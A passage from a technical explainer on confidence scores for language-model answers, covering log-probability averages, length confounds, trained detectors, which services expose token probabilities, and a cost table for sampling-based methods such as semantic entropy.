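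Scores averaged over the whole reasoning text are more promising for withholding answers than for choosing among samples. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* tested four such averages, including one of log-probabilities. In all 60 combinations of model, dataset and score, the averages distinguished between questions better than between answers to the same question. Iwase and colleagues found that self-certainty, a related score, had an AUROC below 0.5 within questions in 8 of 20 combinations.

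Length may explain much of the success of token-confidence filters. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) concludes that, on the reasoning texts it studied, these filters mostly detect length. They can still work because shorter reasoning is more often correct.

Trained detectors don't clearly solve the problem either. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, tested more than ten methods on 347,496 reasoning texts from six open models, with questions from medicine, law, finance, maths and general reasoning. The best average AUROC was 0.67. They left out repeated sampling, which gave the best results in Althoubi's tests, because generating several reasoning texts of thousands of tokens for each question would take too much computation.

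### Which services return token probabilities?

Total and per-token log-probability can be computed only if the service returns the probability of each token the model writes. In 2024, Plaut and colleagues obtained these probabilities from OpenAI for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo. Bouchard and colleagues later obtained them for GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and both Gemini 2.5 models, but not for Llama 4 through the service they used. Llama 4's weights are public, so access depends on the service as well as the model. Access may have changed since these tests and can change with each model version, so an operator should check the provider's current documentation for the exact model.

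Access to a model's log-probabilities doesn't guarantee a useful score. The Gemini 2.5 models returned log-probabilities, but these had almost no correlation with the accuracy of the biographies. This may be partly because both models reason before they answer.

Without token probabilities, an operator can still use cluster size. Another workaround is to have an open model assign probabilities to the closed model's text. This measures how unlikely the text is under the open model, and it gave poor results in HalluEntity.

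### What the scores cost

Log-probability adds almost nothing to the cost of a greedy answer, because the model computes the token probabilities anyway. Suppose generating an answer costs $g$ and comparing two answers costs $e$. Drawing $M$ samples and sorting them into clusters then costs up to

$$Mg + \frac{M(M-1)}{2}e.$$

Semantic entropy requires the full set of clusters, but a filter that uses only the cluster size of one displayed answer can skip most of the comparisons. It compares each sample with that answer, which takes $M$ comparisons.

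The table applies this reasoning and the cost formulas of Bouchard and colleagues to an answer with five sentences and 25 claims. It is based on ten samples in addition to the displayed answer and, when re-asking, six short answers to each question.

| Method | Extra generations | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Total or per-token log-probability | 0 | 0 |
| Cluster size of the displayed answer | 10 | 10 |
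| Semantic entropy of the whole answer | 10 | up to 45 |
| Support for each sentence | 10 | 50 |
| Support for each claim | 11 | 250 |
| Graph that links claims to samples | 31 | about 750 |
| Re-asking about each claim | 176 | 125 |

The generations differ in length, so the counts are only a rough guide to price. For one-word answers, the comparisons can cost more than the samples. If a reasoning model writes 5,000 tokens per answer, ten samples add 50,000 tokens, and comparing the final answers costs very little. A service can generate the samples in parallel to reduce the wait, but the price stays the same.

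The easiest way to reduce computation is to use fewer samples. Bouchard and colleagues found almost no improvement beyond five samples when scoring sentences, and they recommend as few as five for claims too. With five samples, scoring each claim takes six extra generations and 125 comparisons.

An operator can also start with a score that takes little compute and draw samples only when that score is inconclusive. In Liu's experimental version, 57% of questions needed only token entropy. On GSM8K's school maths problems, answering only the half with the lowest token entropy raised accuracy from 84.4% to 93.2%. On TruthfulQA, where token entropy was barely better than guessing, the same first step would release many wrong answers with low entropy before any sampling.
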